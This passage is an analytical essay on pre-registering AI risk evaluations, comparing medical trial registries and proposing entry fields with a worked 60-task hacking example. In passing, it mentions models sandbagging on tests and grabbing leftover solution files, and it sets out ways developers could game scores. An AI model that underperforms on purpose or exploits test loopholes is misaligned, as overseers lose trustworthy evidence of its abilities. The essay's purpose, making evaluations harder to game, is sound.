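Researchers who test AI tools on patients use these same registries, and two teams have checked how well they report their results. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) looked at 316 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished before 2021. Within three years of finishing, researchers had disclosed results for only 65 (20.6%), either on the registry or in a journal. The share was higher for randomised trials, at 27 of 74 (36.5%).

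These figures are probably somewhat too low, since Maru and colleagues could miss an article that did not mention the study's registration number in the places they searched. Many of the studies were also observational, meaning researchers recorded what happened without assigning treatments, and US law generally requires results only from studies that assign them. It is unclear whether AI researchers are unusually secretive. When Maru and colleagues counted only trials, 30.1% had results. They cite a 2003 study which found that 31% of ordinary medical trials approved at a Spanish hospital had appeared in journals within three years.

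He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, compared the results researchers posted on registries with those they published. Of 1,106 completed trials of medical AI, 101 had results on a registry. He and colleagues found journal articles for 26 of these, 28 articles in all. None of the articles agreed completely with the registry. Secondary outcomes differed in 19 of the 28 articles, harmful events in 16 and primary outcomes in about a fifth. The registries contained 309 outcomes for these trials and the articles only 110.

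"Complete agreement" is a demanding standard, because He and colleagues counted any difference, even when the article reported more than the registry. The sample of 26 trials is also small and unusual, since most researchers had not posted results at all. But He and colleagues classed just over half of the cases as selective reporting, and they were particularly concerned that articles understated how often patients came to harm. An AI evaluation registry could have the same problem if it collected results but nobody compared them with the system cards.

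### Medicine and AI compared

An AI registry could copy the medical form fairly easily, but the conditions that make the form useful are often different.

| | Medical trial | AI risk evaluation | Effect on a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers test | A drug with a fixed formula | A model that can change weekly | Harder |
| Time needed | Often years | Days, for automated tests | Harder to set a deadline for plans, easier to get prompt results |
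| Size and cost | Often hundreds of patients, at great expense | Thousands of cheap runs | Easier to check, harder to prevent rehearsals |
| Duties to participants | Consent and ethics review | Usually none | Easier to publish data, harder to know a test exists |
| Regulator | Sees plans and full results | Usually sees what the developer shares | Harder |
| Result the sponsor wants | A clear benefit | Usually no sign of danger | Harder |

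Prozac won US approval in 1987 and is still one of the most widely used antidepressants, so doctors can still learn about the drug they prescribe from a trial run in the 1990s. An AI developer, by contrast, can retrain a model, change its instructions or add new tools between the test and the release. An AI registry would therefore need to record exactly which version the evaluators tested, and someone would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new test, a question that rarely arises with drugs.

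The medical deadlines would be useless for AI evaluations, which run much faster than trials. A developer with 21 days' grace could run an automated test, read the scores and then register a plan that fits them. A year to post results is also far too long. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after disclosing that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Developers could post results within days because software records them as the test runs, so they would have less excuse for delay than a hospital that has to follow up hundreds of patients.

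Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million. A company can hide the result of such a trial, but it can hardly run one privately to see the result and then register a second. An AI developer can do this with an evaluation, perhaps in an afternoon. A dated plan therefore proves less in AI, unless the tester had no access to the model before filing the plan or there is a reliable record of earlier runs.

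Tests that are easy to repeat also have advantages. An outsider with access to the same model can repeat them, and more runs reduce the effect of chance. If the true success rate is about half, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points in a trial with 500 patients and 0.5 points in a test with 10,000 independent runs. However, repeating the same few tasks thousands of times does not show how the model would do on different ones.

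People who join a medical trial accept some risk, partly in the hope that others will learn from it. Maru and colleagues cite the view that researchers who leave results unpublished break an implied contract with these participants. It is also easy to find out that a trial took place, because an ethics board has to approve it and the patients and hospitals know about it. A benchmark run on a company's own computers has no participants and may have no outside witnesses. The developer doesn't have to worry about medical privacy, but there is one less moral reason to publish and no easy way for others to find out that the test happened. Uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, are an exception because they do have participants, and a medical registry's form would fit them with few changes.

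The FDA receives trial plans before the trials begin and results whether or not they are favourable, so companies cannot easily hide a trial from it or change the main outcome unnoticed. Turner and colleagues could therefore compare the FDA's files with the journals to find what was missing. An AI registry would have no such complete file to be compared with, which makes it more valuable but also makes its effectiveness much harder to check.

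The most important difference is that a drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, while an AI developer testing for dangers hopes to find none. Naming the primary outcome in advance stops a drug company from searching for a measure that shows a benefit, but it does little to stop a weak test from missing a danger. (Tests of safeguards are closer to drug trials, since the developer hopes to show that the safeguards work.) If registration reduced bias in danger tests, alarming results would become more common, whereas in medicine impressive results became less common. Researchers adapting Decker and Ottaviani's method would have to look for an excess of scores just below developers' thresholds, which is impossible when the thresholds are not numbers.

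In a noninferiority trial, medical researchers hope to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which only 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Yet all 17 noninferiority trials among them found that the new treatment was either better than the old one or not worse by more than the margin. Researchers may have chosen this design for treatments they had good reason to think were equivalent. But a trial can also pass because the margin is generous, or because participants did not take their medicine and the two groups ended up alike. Regulators therefore expect researchers to justify the margin in advance and to show that the trial could have detected a difference. The equivalent for an AI danger test would be to register the threshold together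 with evidence that the elicitation was strong enough to reveal the ability being tested.

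## Who has proposed registering AI safety studies, and for what purpose

People have suggested registering AI studies in advance for three reasons. Some researchers want to keep failed experiments from going unreported. People who design audits of AI companies want outsiders to be able to trust the auditors' conclusions. One proposal, written for a world where governments have agreed to halt the most advanced AI research, would use registration to find and stop forbidden projects. The purpose largely determines who should read the plan, whether the public can see it and whether anyone can reject it.

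### Better science

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a registry linked to a journal. The journal would guarantee to publish the results even if the method failed, so the arrangement would be much like a Registered Report with a searchable database attached.

Scher hoped this would save researchers from repeating each other's failures. A more speculative benefit was better forecasts of how AI systems will behave. Developers may need complex forecasts, and automated researchers could base them on thousands of small studies that no person would have time to read. The forecasts would be less reliable if those studies included only successes.

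Even so, Scher decided that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea". Learning that someone tried a technique and failed is almost useless unless they were competent, so someone would have to review the submissions, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Researchers would also have to write up failures for a journal that their colleagues might not respect, and the database would need many researchers to join. Private work would be missing, and hazardous work would be awkward to include or leave out. Scher also worried that researchers who could see each other's plans would all make the same bets, though seeing those plans might instead stop them from all trying the same bad idea first. Scher suggested two ways to get some of the benefit with less effort: well-known researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small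 grants for writing them up.

These are good objections to a voluntary database for a whole research community, but they apply differently to risk evaluations. A few developers run most of the tests that affect releases, so far fewer people would have to cooperate. Readers also want to know the result of a release test whether or not it is interesting. But the private work that Scher expected to lose is what an evaluation registry would need to capture. The cheaper alternatives wouldn't help with that, because a small grant that might persuade a student to write up a failed experiment won't persuade a company to publish an alarming one.

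Machine learning researchers have already tried basing publication decisions on study plans. In *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues set out the idea for a workshop at that year's NeurIPS conference. They thought researchers cared too much about beating the best existing score and so left out their failures, which other groups then wasted time repeating. At this workshop too, reviewers accepted papers on their reasoning and design, before the researchers ran the experiments. The resulting volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 finished papers.

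The second attempt produced much less. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues reported in *The pre-registration workshop* that several people had asked them to repeat the exercise, and the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals for 2021. The researchers were due to hear of their acceptance in October and had until the following May to submit results. Reviewers would then check that they had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments, so disappointing results would not count against them. Yet the computer science bibliography dblp lists only three finished papers in its entry for the workshop, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*.

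The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest. The offer of publication evidently wasn't enough to get them to report results. But the website lists all ten proposals, so anyone can work out which seven teams' results are missing.

A little evidence suggests that planning ahead improves this kind of research. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes interviews with machine learning researchers who tried a registration template on a sample prediction task. Without the template, several of them might have produced biased estimates of how well their models would predict new data. Interviews about one exercise can't show how common that problem is, but they suggest that even experienced researchers can have it.

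Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want conferences and journals to require pre-registration, a stronger measure than workshops, which they describe as small initiatives with few submissions. They also want larger samples and more publication of negative results. They are mainly concerned with policymakers, who have to decide which AI risks deserve attention while research piles up. By their count, the number of computing papers published each year rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024. They argue that if much of this research is unreliable, companies that know more than the government can exploit the confusion to influence the rules.

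One of their examples is a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. By some accounts, European governments used it to justify spending cuts. Other economists later found errors in its calculations. The case shows how much an unreliable study can matter, but pre-registration would probably not have helped, since researchers can follow a plan faithfully and still miscalculate. Sharing the data would have been more useful.

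Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. They also accept that a mandate would need conferences, journals and reviewers to agree to it. Even with their agreement, the mandate would not cover system cards.

### Credible assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts use confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI companies, and publish conclusions that the public can rely on. They suggest that auditors pre-register their evaluation protocols, stating the questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. They call pre-registration an accepted best practice in the sciences and argue that it keeps auditors from devising explanations after seeing early findings.

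The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of a long report. It is in some tension with Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should be free to choose their methods and to change the scope of an audit when something unexpected turns up. They warn that a narrow scope can let organisations "meet commitments in form but not in substance". An auditor could register the main tests and keep this freedom by labelling anything added later. But someone would still have to decide where to file the plans and whether the public could read them. PREP-Eval, the evaluation protocol mentioned earlier, also leaves the choice of host open.

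The closest thing to a registry in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is a "live AI assurance tracker", a public website that would show each company's policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. They worry that companies can shop around for a friendly auditor. Private contracts govern most outside assessments today, and sometimes the public doesn't know who the evaluator was. It would help if the tracker also listed the date and plan of each audit. If auditors had to register each audit at the start, a company that dropped one auditor and hired another would leave an unfinished entry.

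AISI's internal pre-registration assures only its own staff and the outside advisers who comment on its plans. Each plan includes the headline statements that staff expect to make. This is good practice if staff draft a headline for each possible outcome, but drafting only the one they expect may make it harder for them to abandon.

Governments are starting to ask other evaluators for similar records. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outside evaluators decide what they are testing for before they develop or run a test, and refer to this decision in their report. It also recommends that they record any changes they make to prompts or scoring along the way, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. An evaluator who followed this advice would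 already have much of the material for a registry entry. But if evaluators keep the records themselves, nobody else can tell whether they wrote them before or after seeing the results.

### Screening research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) discusses pre-registration for a different purpose, which is to help governments verify an international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. The agreement would ban some AI research and allow other research under supervision. Organisations capable of the banned work, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would send their research plans to an inspection authority, which would look for projects that might break the rules.

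Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also remove an excuse for banned research, because either the authority had approved the plan by mistake or the company had evaded the system, which would itself be a flagrant violation. The authority would have trouble with plans whose consequences are hard to predict, which is common in research. Scher compares the process to the ethics boards that review research on people and to the FDA's review of drug trials, but thinks software could make it much faster.

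Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, and ranks pre-registration seventh in priority among the 12 meant for organisations that have declared themselves to the authority. People running a secret project would not file a plan, and they might not need much equipment either. Research that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind two well-known AI models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, which is too little for inspectors to detect reliably. Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification measures to suppress legitimate research or political opposition.

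A system for stopping research needs a different design from one for recording tests. A trial registry will accept a badly designed plan and let readers criticise it. A screening authority decides whether the work may go ahead, so it needs a full plan early but doesn't need to publish it, and it may not need the researchers to report their results. The incentives differ too, because an evaluator gains credibility from a precise plan, while a company seeking permission has a reason to describe its work in vague and harmless terms.

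In medicine, ethics boards and the FDA can stop a trial, while ClinicalTrials.gov only records it. There are good reasons to separate approval from registration for AI risk evaluations too. A developer waiting for permission would have an excuse not to test its model. An authority might also forbid some elicitation methods, such as extra training on a dangerous subject, because they make a model more capable. The remaining tests would then understate the danger. The authority could exempt evaluations, but it would still have to check that companies weren't labeling ordinary research as evaluation to qualify.

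### Who could run a registry

In *Accelerate AI Trust*, an August 2026 commentary, Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues ask people who run clinical trials to create a shared record of how AI tools have performed in jobs such as recruiting patients and designing protocols. They want it to include failures, which companies hesitate to share because regulators might treat a failure as a breach of the rules and competitors might benefit. The record would hold outcomes rather than advance plans, but their three criteria for its steward would suit an AI evaluation registry equally well. The steward should have standing with all the groups involved, govern itself transparently and accountably, and have no commercial stake in the results.

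Vulcano and colleagues rule out any single sponsor, technology vendor or service provider as the host. They suggest bodies through which competing drug companies already cooperate on matters such as data standards. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers. It has standing with the companies, but its members all have a commercial stake in how their models are judged. That leaves four main kinds of host.

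| Host | Independence | Authority | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | Fairly good, though many researchers have industry ties | Can refuse papers but not system cards | Poor, since it exists to publish | Low in money, high in reviewers' time |
| Government institute | No need for company money, but exposed to politics | Potentially strong, if the law backs it | Good | Moderate to high, paid by taxpayers |
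| Evaluators' association | Members need developers to give them access | Covers only its members' tests | Fair, since members already handle confidential material | Low to moderate |
| Independent nonprofit | Depends on its funders | None without outside support | Depends on what it spends on security | Low for public plans, higher for sealed ones |

A journal or conference could review proposals most carefully, but it would probably be too slow for tests before a release. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop scheduled nearly five weeks between the deadline for five-page proposals and the decisions, longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first disclosure about the model's cyber abilities. Review also takes a lot of expert time. On the workshop's website, the organizers thank more than 60 reviewers for an event that accepted ten proposals.

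Government institutes are used to keeping secrets. AISI divides its staff into groups with different access and uses code names for companies and testing exercises. A government could also back its registry with penalties. *AI Model Registries* recommends this for a register of the models themselves, with fines set as a percentage of a developer's annual turnover. But governments change their AI policy goals. AISI replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025, and the international network behind the NAAIMES guidance also dropped a name that referred to safety and now emphasises helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. An institute that ran both evaluations and the registry would also keep the official record of its own work.

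The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The forum also recommends terms for contracts between evaluators and developers. Adding a duty to register studies would be a fairly small step, and an evaluator could insist on a standard clause more easily than negotiate one alone. But the clause would not cover most tests, because developers run those themselves.

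Some researchers already register their studies with a nonprofit host. Gringras and Salahshoor, for instance, registered their protocol on the Open Science Framework and list their departures from it. They say they registered it before posting their paper online, but that alone doesn't establish whether they registered it before they had the data. The service accepts plans from anyone but can't require researchers to file them.

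Sealed plans would need more secure storage. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose. The UK AI Security Institute says the same article argues for transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold details that could help attackers or spoil a test. A host that held those details would attract thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR, which runs evaluations and investigations, also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A registry would need far less, but security would probably be a large part of its budget.

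Whoever funds a registry could put pressure on its host. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If developers split a registry's costs equally, at least seven would have to contribute to keep each share below 15%, and at least 11 to keep it below 10%. A registry is less exposed than an auditor because it doesn't judge anyone's model, but its funders could still press it to require fewer details or publish more slowly.

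The organisation that hosts a registry doesn't have to be the one that enforces its use. A government library ran ClinicalTrials.gov, while journal editors pressured researchers into using it. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A body like that could require auditors to file their plans with a separate archive. This looks more promising than giving one organisation both jobs, because companies would have less reason to try to control an archive that had no power over them.

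### Whether the field is too young

One objection to all these proposals is that researchers don't yet know how to test for some of the most serious AI risks, so a fixed plan would commit them to a bad test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, strongly supports this objection, although it is about the risk that people lose control of AI, not about registration. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and models may do well on the existing tests only because their training taught them to. Cotra therefore thinks investigators most need to produce more evidence, by forming hypotheses and finding creative ways to check them.

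Plans for studying AI can also go out of date quickly. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra recalls a randomised trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR studied tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dreaded doing their normal tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

Yet in the same essay Cotra lists preregistration, with reproducibility and peer review, among the scientific norms that are easier to verify than personal virtue. The two positions are compatible, because writing a plan forces people to state their claim precisely. A company can say in a press release that its model is under control, but it can't test the claim in that form. To register a test, it would have to say what the model will get the chance to do, how often it may misbehave, and what the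 company will do if it exceeds that limit. If the staff can't fill in those details, outsiders could learn before the release that the claim was too vague to test.

Researchers in other young areas of AI have written plans with real consequences. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) is about changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Before every paid experiment, the researchers recorded in a dated plan what they would conclude from each kind of outcome, including unwelcome ones. Two of the unwelcome conclusions applied, and the researchers reported them while admitting that they would have preferred otherwise.

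A precise claim can still measure the wrong thing. NAAIMES warns that evaluators who automate their grading may drift towards measuring what software can easily score rather than what they wanted to know. Registration could add to that pressure, because it is easier to commit to a number than to a judgement. For a risk like loss of control, an honest entry might state only the question, the access investigators will have and the time they will spend, without a threshold that nobody could defend. Readers couldn't use such an entry to check a prediction, but they would know that the investigation had started and could ask what it found.

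## What the entry must contain before results are known

A developer who registers a plan "to test the model's hacking ability" can do almost anything afterwards and still claim to have followed the plan. How much an entry constrains the developer depends on which choices the developer has to write down.

Guidance on what an entry must contain is recent and limited. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out that no standards existed for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI), although the European Union's AI Act requires tests of models that pose systemic risk. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers advice on benchmarks and uplift studies. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval* that RAND's guidance recommends pre-registration as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it. NAAIMES,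 which defines pre-registration much as AISI does, called it best practice for AI evaluations in July 2026.

Reuel and colleagues, who based their reporting framework on 52 papers, include pre-registration at two points. Whoever builds a test should file a design plan before building it, and whoever runs the test should file an analysis plan before the run, with checks that outsiders can verify. The design plan matters because a developer who builds its own test could quietly discard the tasks its model solves before there is any test to register. But Reuel and colleagues left these commitments to separate registration systems instead of building them into their own tool, because published documents rarely contain them and earlier reporting tools failed when evaluators had to fill in too much.

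This guidance, together with plans that researchers have actually filed, points to about eleven fields for a risk evaluation.

### The claim, the decision and the model

The claim should be one sentence that the result could prove false, such as "the model cannot break into a fully updated server without human help". The developer writes the decision that depends on the result next to it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports similar advice from the French national institute for AI evaluation, which tells teams short of time or money to settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

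These two fields stop a developer from running a test for one purpose and citing it for another. Without them, a developer could run a quick check that a new version is no better at chemistry than the last one, then cite it in a system card as evidence that the model is safe. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to state which aspects of an ability the test leaves out, which limits what anyone can claim from the result.

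The third field identifies the model. Without it, a developer could test a weaker version than the one it releases, or test several and report the one that did worst. A name is not enough, because companies that host the same model can run it with different memory limits or at lower numerical precision, and NAAIMES warns that its abilities can differ materially as a result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a stricter method, used in testing an AI agent that picks its own research topic. The researchers registered a SHA-256 hash of every file in the system, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer also has to state whether the model's safeguards are on or off and why, so that it cannot present a refusal as an inability.

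Researchers can even register a test of a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses how easily researchers can try different models and settings until one gives the result they want. The team tried its method on 14 existing models, then filed its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. It committed to treating the first eligible model released after that date as the real test. That model was Grok 4.20, which nobody on the team could have tried the test on before filing. The team labelled the results for five later models exploratory. A developer testing its own model can't achieve quite the same separation, because its staff see partly trained versions for months, but it could file the plan before training ends.

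### Tasks, effort and runs

The entry needs the rule for choosing tasks and the list of tasks, or a cryptographic hash of the list if the tasks are secret. Otherwise a developer could pick tasks on which its model happens to fail, or drop some after seeing the scores. The difficulty of the tasks also matters, because a developer could get a reassuring score on almost any model by setting tasks that no current system can do. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for its purpose.

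Evaluators need to set aside some tasks for practice. NAAIMES suggests using two to five for a first look at how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It calls mixing these sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. In a test of a dangerous ability, mixing them makes the model look more capable, so a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to do it deliberately. But in a test of safeguards, a developer who tunes them against the same attacks used for the final score will overstate how well they work.

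The elicitation field stops a developer from getting a low score by not trying hard. The developer can't register the final prompts in advance, but can register who will do the work, for how long, with which tools and at what cost per attempt. These figures have to be minimums, because a developer who promises "up to two weeks" of elicitation can keep the promise by stopping after an afternoon. If evaluators also keep the record of changes that NAAIMES recommends, readers can see whether they spent the time well.

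The number of runs is the next field, because a tester who can run a model again after a bad result, or dismiss that result as a technical fault, can wait for a good one. The researchers behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* registered five runs, numbered 015 to 019, and promised to report every run whose start message they sent. They would not exclude or repeat any run after seeing its result. This is a good rule because sending a message is an event that leaves a record, whereas "a valid run" is a matter of opinion. (After seeing three results, they amended the plan to count an earlier pilot run as well.)

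### Scoring, analysis and the verdict

Reasonable-looking scoring rules can produce very different results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any given task in a single attempt, and the tester allows ten attempts at each. Its average score over all attempts will be about 20%. If the tester counts a task as solved after one success, the model will solve about 89% of them. If the tester requires success in more than half of the attempts, it will solve fewer than 1%. NAAIMES recommends choosing the rule that fits the ability being tested. For hacking, that would normally be the one-success rule, because an attacker usually needs to succeed only once.

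When another AI model does the grading, the developer also has to name the grader and register its instructions. For part of its scoring, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* required AI reviewers from at least two model families other than the agent's own, so that no model would grade work from its own family. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what AI models leave out of medical answers, registered a plan to compare one of its AI graders with physicians and revise the grader's instructions if agreement fell below 0.60 on a scale that allows for chance. The researchers acknowledge that they never ran this check, and readers can hold them to it only because they had registered the threshold.

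Naming the primary outcome prevents outcome switching, which means reporting a different main measure from the registered one without saying so. The measure should suit the risk. NAAIMES notes that an average describes typical performance, while a worst-case figure may be better for assessing risk. The analysis field covers how the developer will turn the raw scores into that measure, including how it will treat crashed runs and questions the model refuses to answer. It also needs a rule on cheating. Models sometimes get a high score by finding a solution file left on the test machine, and an evaluator is right to discount this. But a developer who decides what counts as cheating only after seeing the results could discount genuine successes too, particularly in hacking tests, which are meant to measure the ability to find an unintended way in.

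A stopping rule says when the test ends. Without one, a developer can check the score each day and stop when it is favourable. The threshold field prevents the developer from deciding, after seeing the score, that it falls below the level of concern, and the action field prevents it from crossing the threshold and doing nothing. "We will review our safeguards" is a weak promise because the developer can keep it without changing anything. "We will not release the model until a new, registered test shows that the safeguards hold" is much stronger.

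Existing guidance is weakest on these last two fields. NAAIMES treats interpreting results as outside its scope, and Carro and colleagues do not cover in detail how to use results to decide whether to release a model.

### A 60-task test

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model can exploit software flaws without human help. Before the test, it files this entry.

| Field | What the developer writes |
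|---|---|
| Claim and decision | The model can solve fewer than 20% of tasks like these. The result decides whether it goes on general release. |
| Model and safeguards | The release candidate, with the hash of its files. Safeguards off. |
| Tasks | 60, drawn at random from a pool of 240. The other 180 are for practice. |
| Elicitation | At least three engineers for ten working days, with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum. |
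| Runs | Ten attempts per task. A repeat only if the target machine fails to start. |
| Scoring | Software checks whether the model found a hidden flag. One success in ten attempts solves the task. |
| Primary outcome | The share of the 60 tasks that the model solves. |
| Analysis | A 95% Wilson interval. Refusals count as failures. |
| Stopping rule | After all 60 tasks. Nobody looks at the scores before then. |
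| Threshold | The developer clears the model only if the upper end of the interval is below 20%. |
| Action | Otherwise, no general release until added safeguards pass a separately registered test. |

The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which true success rates are compatible with an observed one. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the upper end is

[p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

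where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With five successes in 60, p is 8.3% and the upper end is about 18.1%, so the developer clears the model. With six, p is 10% and the upper end is about 20.1%, so it doesn't.

Suppose the model solves six of the 60 tasks. Someone at the company will point out that it failed 90% of them and that the limit was a 20% success rate. If the developer had not registered a rule for interpreting the result, it could now choose among several that look respectable.

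| Rule for clearing the model | Figure that has to be below 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (registered) | 20.1% | Not cleared |
| Observed success rate | 10.0% | Cleared |
| Upper end of the 90% Wilson interval | 18.2% | Cleared |
| Upper end of the simplest textbook 95% interval | 17.6% | Cleared |
| 95% Wilson interval, after dropping one solved task as faulty | 18.4% | Cleared |

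The developer could also test the model on another 20 tasks. If it solved two of them, its success rate would still be 10%, but with eight successes in 80 the upper end of the confidence interval would fall to 18.5%. An 80-task test is fine in itself, but adding tasks only after a failure makes a pass more likely, because the developer gets a second chance to pass and never has to retest a passing result.

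Someone who wanted to block the release could also switch rules after seeing the results. With five successes, the registered rule clears the model, but the upper end of a 99% interval is 22.1%.

These rules give quite different levels of protection. Suppose the model's true success rate on such tasks is 20%, and the 60 in the test are independent and typical. The developer would wrongly clear the model about 1% of the time under the registered rule, and about 45% of the time if it looked only at the observed rate.

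The strict rule can also fail safe models. A model that can solve 10% of such tasks has a 44% chance of passing, while one that can solve 5% has a 92% chance. The developer can fix this by using more tasks. With 200 tasks and the same rule, the 10% model would pass about 97% of the time. Developers should do this calculation before they file, as NAAIMES recommends. If a developer discovers after a narrow failure that the test was too small, the complaint will be fair, but nobody will be able to distinguish it from an excuse.

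The calculation also shows why the developer wrote 240 tasks. If it had written only 60 and set aside 80% for practice, it would have had 12 left for the final score. Even if the model had solved none of the 12, the upper end would have been about 24%, too high to pass. NAAIMES says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks usually matters more.

### The PREP-Eval protocol

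The most complete procedure for preparing an entry is PREP-Eval, which has six phases. Carro and colleagues modelled it on a late-1990s procedure for data-mining projects and added pre-registration.

1. Goals and objectives: evaluators state why they are testing, what they will measure and what would count as success. They also take stock of their resources, constraints and existing knowledge of the model.
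2. Evaluation design: they look at the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis. The popularity of a benchmark is not a sufficient reason for using it.
3. Project plan: they write the plan and circulate it for comment. At step 3.2 they file it in a repository that records the date.
4. Data collection: they set up the test, run a pilot if they need one, then collect and clean the full data.
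5. Data analysis: they explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how far they can trust it.
6. Conclusions and review: they draw conclusions, review how the work went and decide what to do next. At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains any deviations.

Carro and colleagues call the filings at steps 3.2 and 6.4 the desirable minimum. Evaluators may go back and revise earlier steps, and may keep the first filing private or share it only with a review board. Carro and colleagues prefer public filing, partly because it discourages people from registering a study they have already done. If a reader asked for even a small change to the plan, those people would have to redo the work to make it.

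PREP-Eval would need some changes to work for risk evaluations. Evaluators define success in the first phase, but they decide on next steps, including whether to release the model, only at step 6.3, after they have the results. A developer that used the protocol unchanged could therefore register its evaluation plan without committing to act on the results. Carro and colleagues also suggest leaving exact timelines out of the filed plan as sensitive or irrelevant, but the time allowed for elicitation is one of the most important parts of a risk evaluation plan.

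The paper and its appendices apply the protocol to six cases:

- red-teaming GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to find prompts that produce false statements
- measuring how fairly AI agents treat each other when they work together
- testing a customer service chatbot
- checking whether a set of test cases is varied enough
- testing language models that use metacognition, or reasoning about their own thinking
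- choosing between two face recognition systems

The first five cases are based on existing studies and the last is hypothetical. Three go through all six phases, while the others stop at pre-registration. They show that very different projects can fit the format. But Carro and colleagues reconstructed the plans from work others had already done, so the cases can't show whether using the protocol makes an evaluation better. None concerns weapons or hacking.

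Carro and colleagues say PREP-Eval may be counterproductive for evaluations on very short timelines, for purely exploratory analysis and for routine tests whose methods and decision rules are already standard. They also think it suits uplift studies less well, since these can borrow established methods from psychology and the social sciences, and they doubt that it covers everything a large company has to do with a frontier model. They think it is most useful when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision. Tests before a release are often both high-stakes and rushed, so the full protocol can be impractical for the evaluations that most need a plan.

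### Declaring the assumptions

An evaluator could fill in all eleven fields honestly and still learn little about the danger, because the tasks are only proxies for it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to list and justify the assumptions that connect their tests to their safety claims.

A developer that concludes a model is safe because it failed a set of tasks makes three assumptions. The first is that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails these tasks would also fail to cause real harm, which is untrue if there is another route. For example, a model that can't write an exploit might still do damage with one that somebody else has written. The third is that the developer's staff have brought out the model's full ability.

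Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can study how criminals work and testers can have more access to the model than criminals do. They see no way at present to justify them for a model that acts on its own, which might find a method no human has thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

Barnett and Thiergart list another seven assumptions that developers make when they use current tests to judge future models. Developers often plan to watch for a lesser ability that would appear before the dangerous one and serve as an early warning. This works only if the lesser ability does come first and developers test often enough to catch it in time. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the two abilities will be, or whether there will be one.

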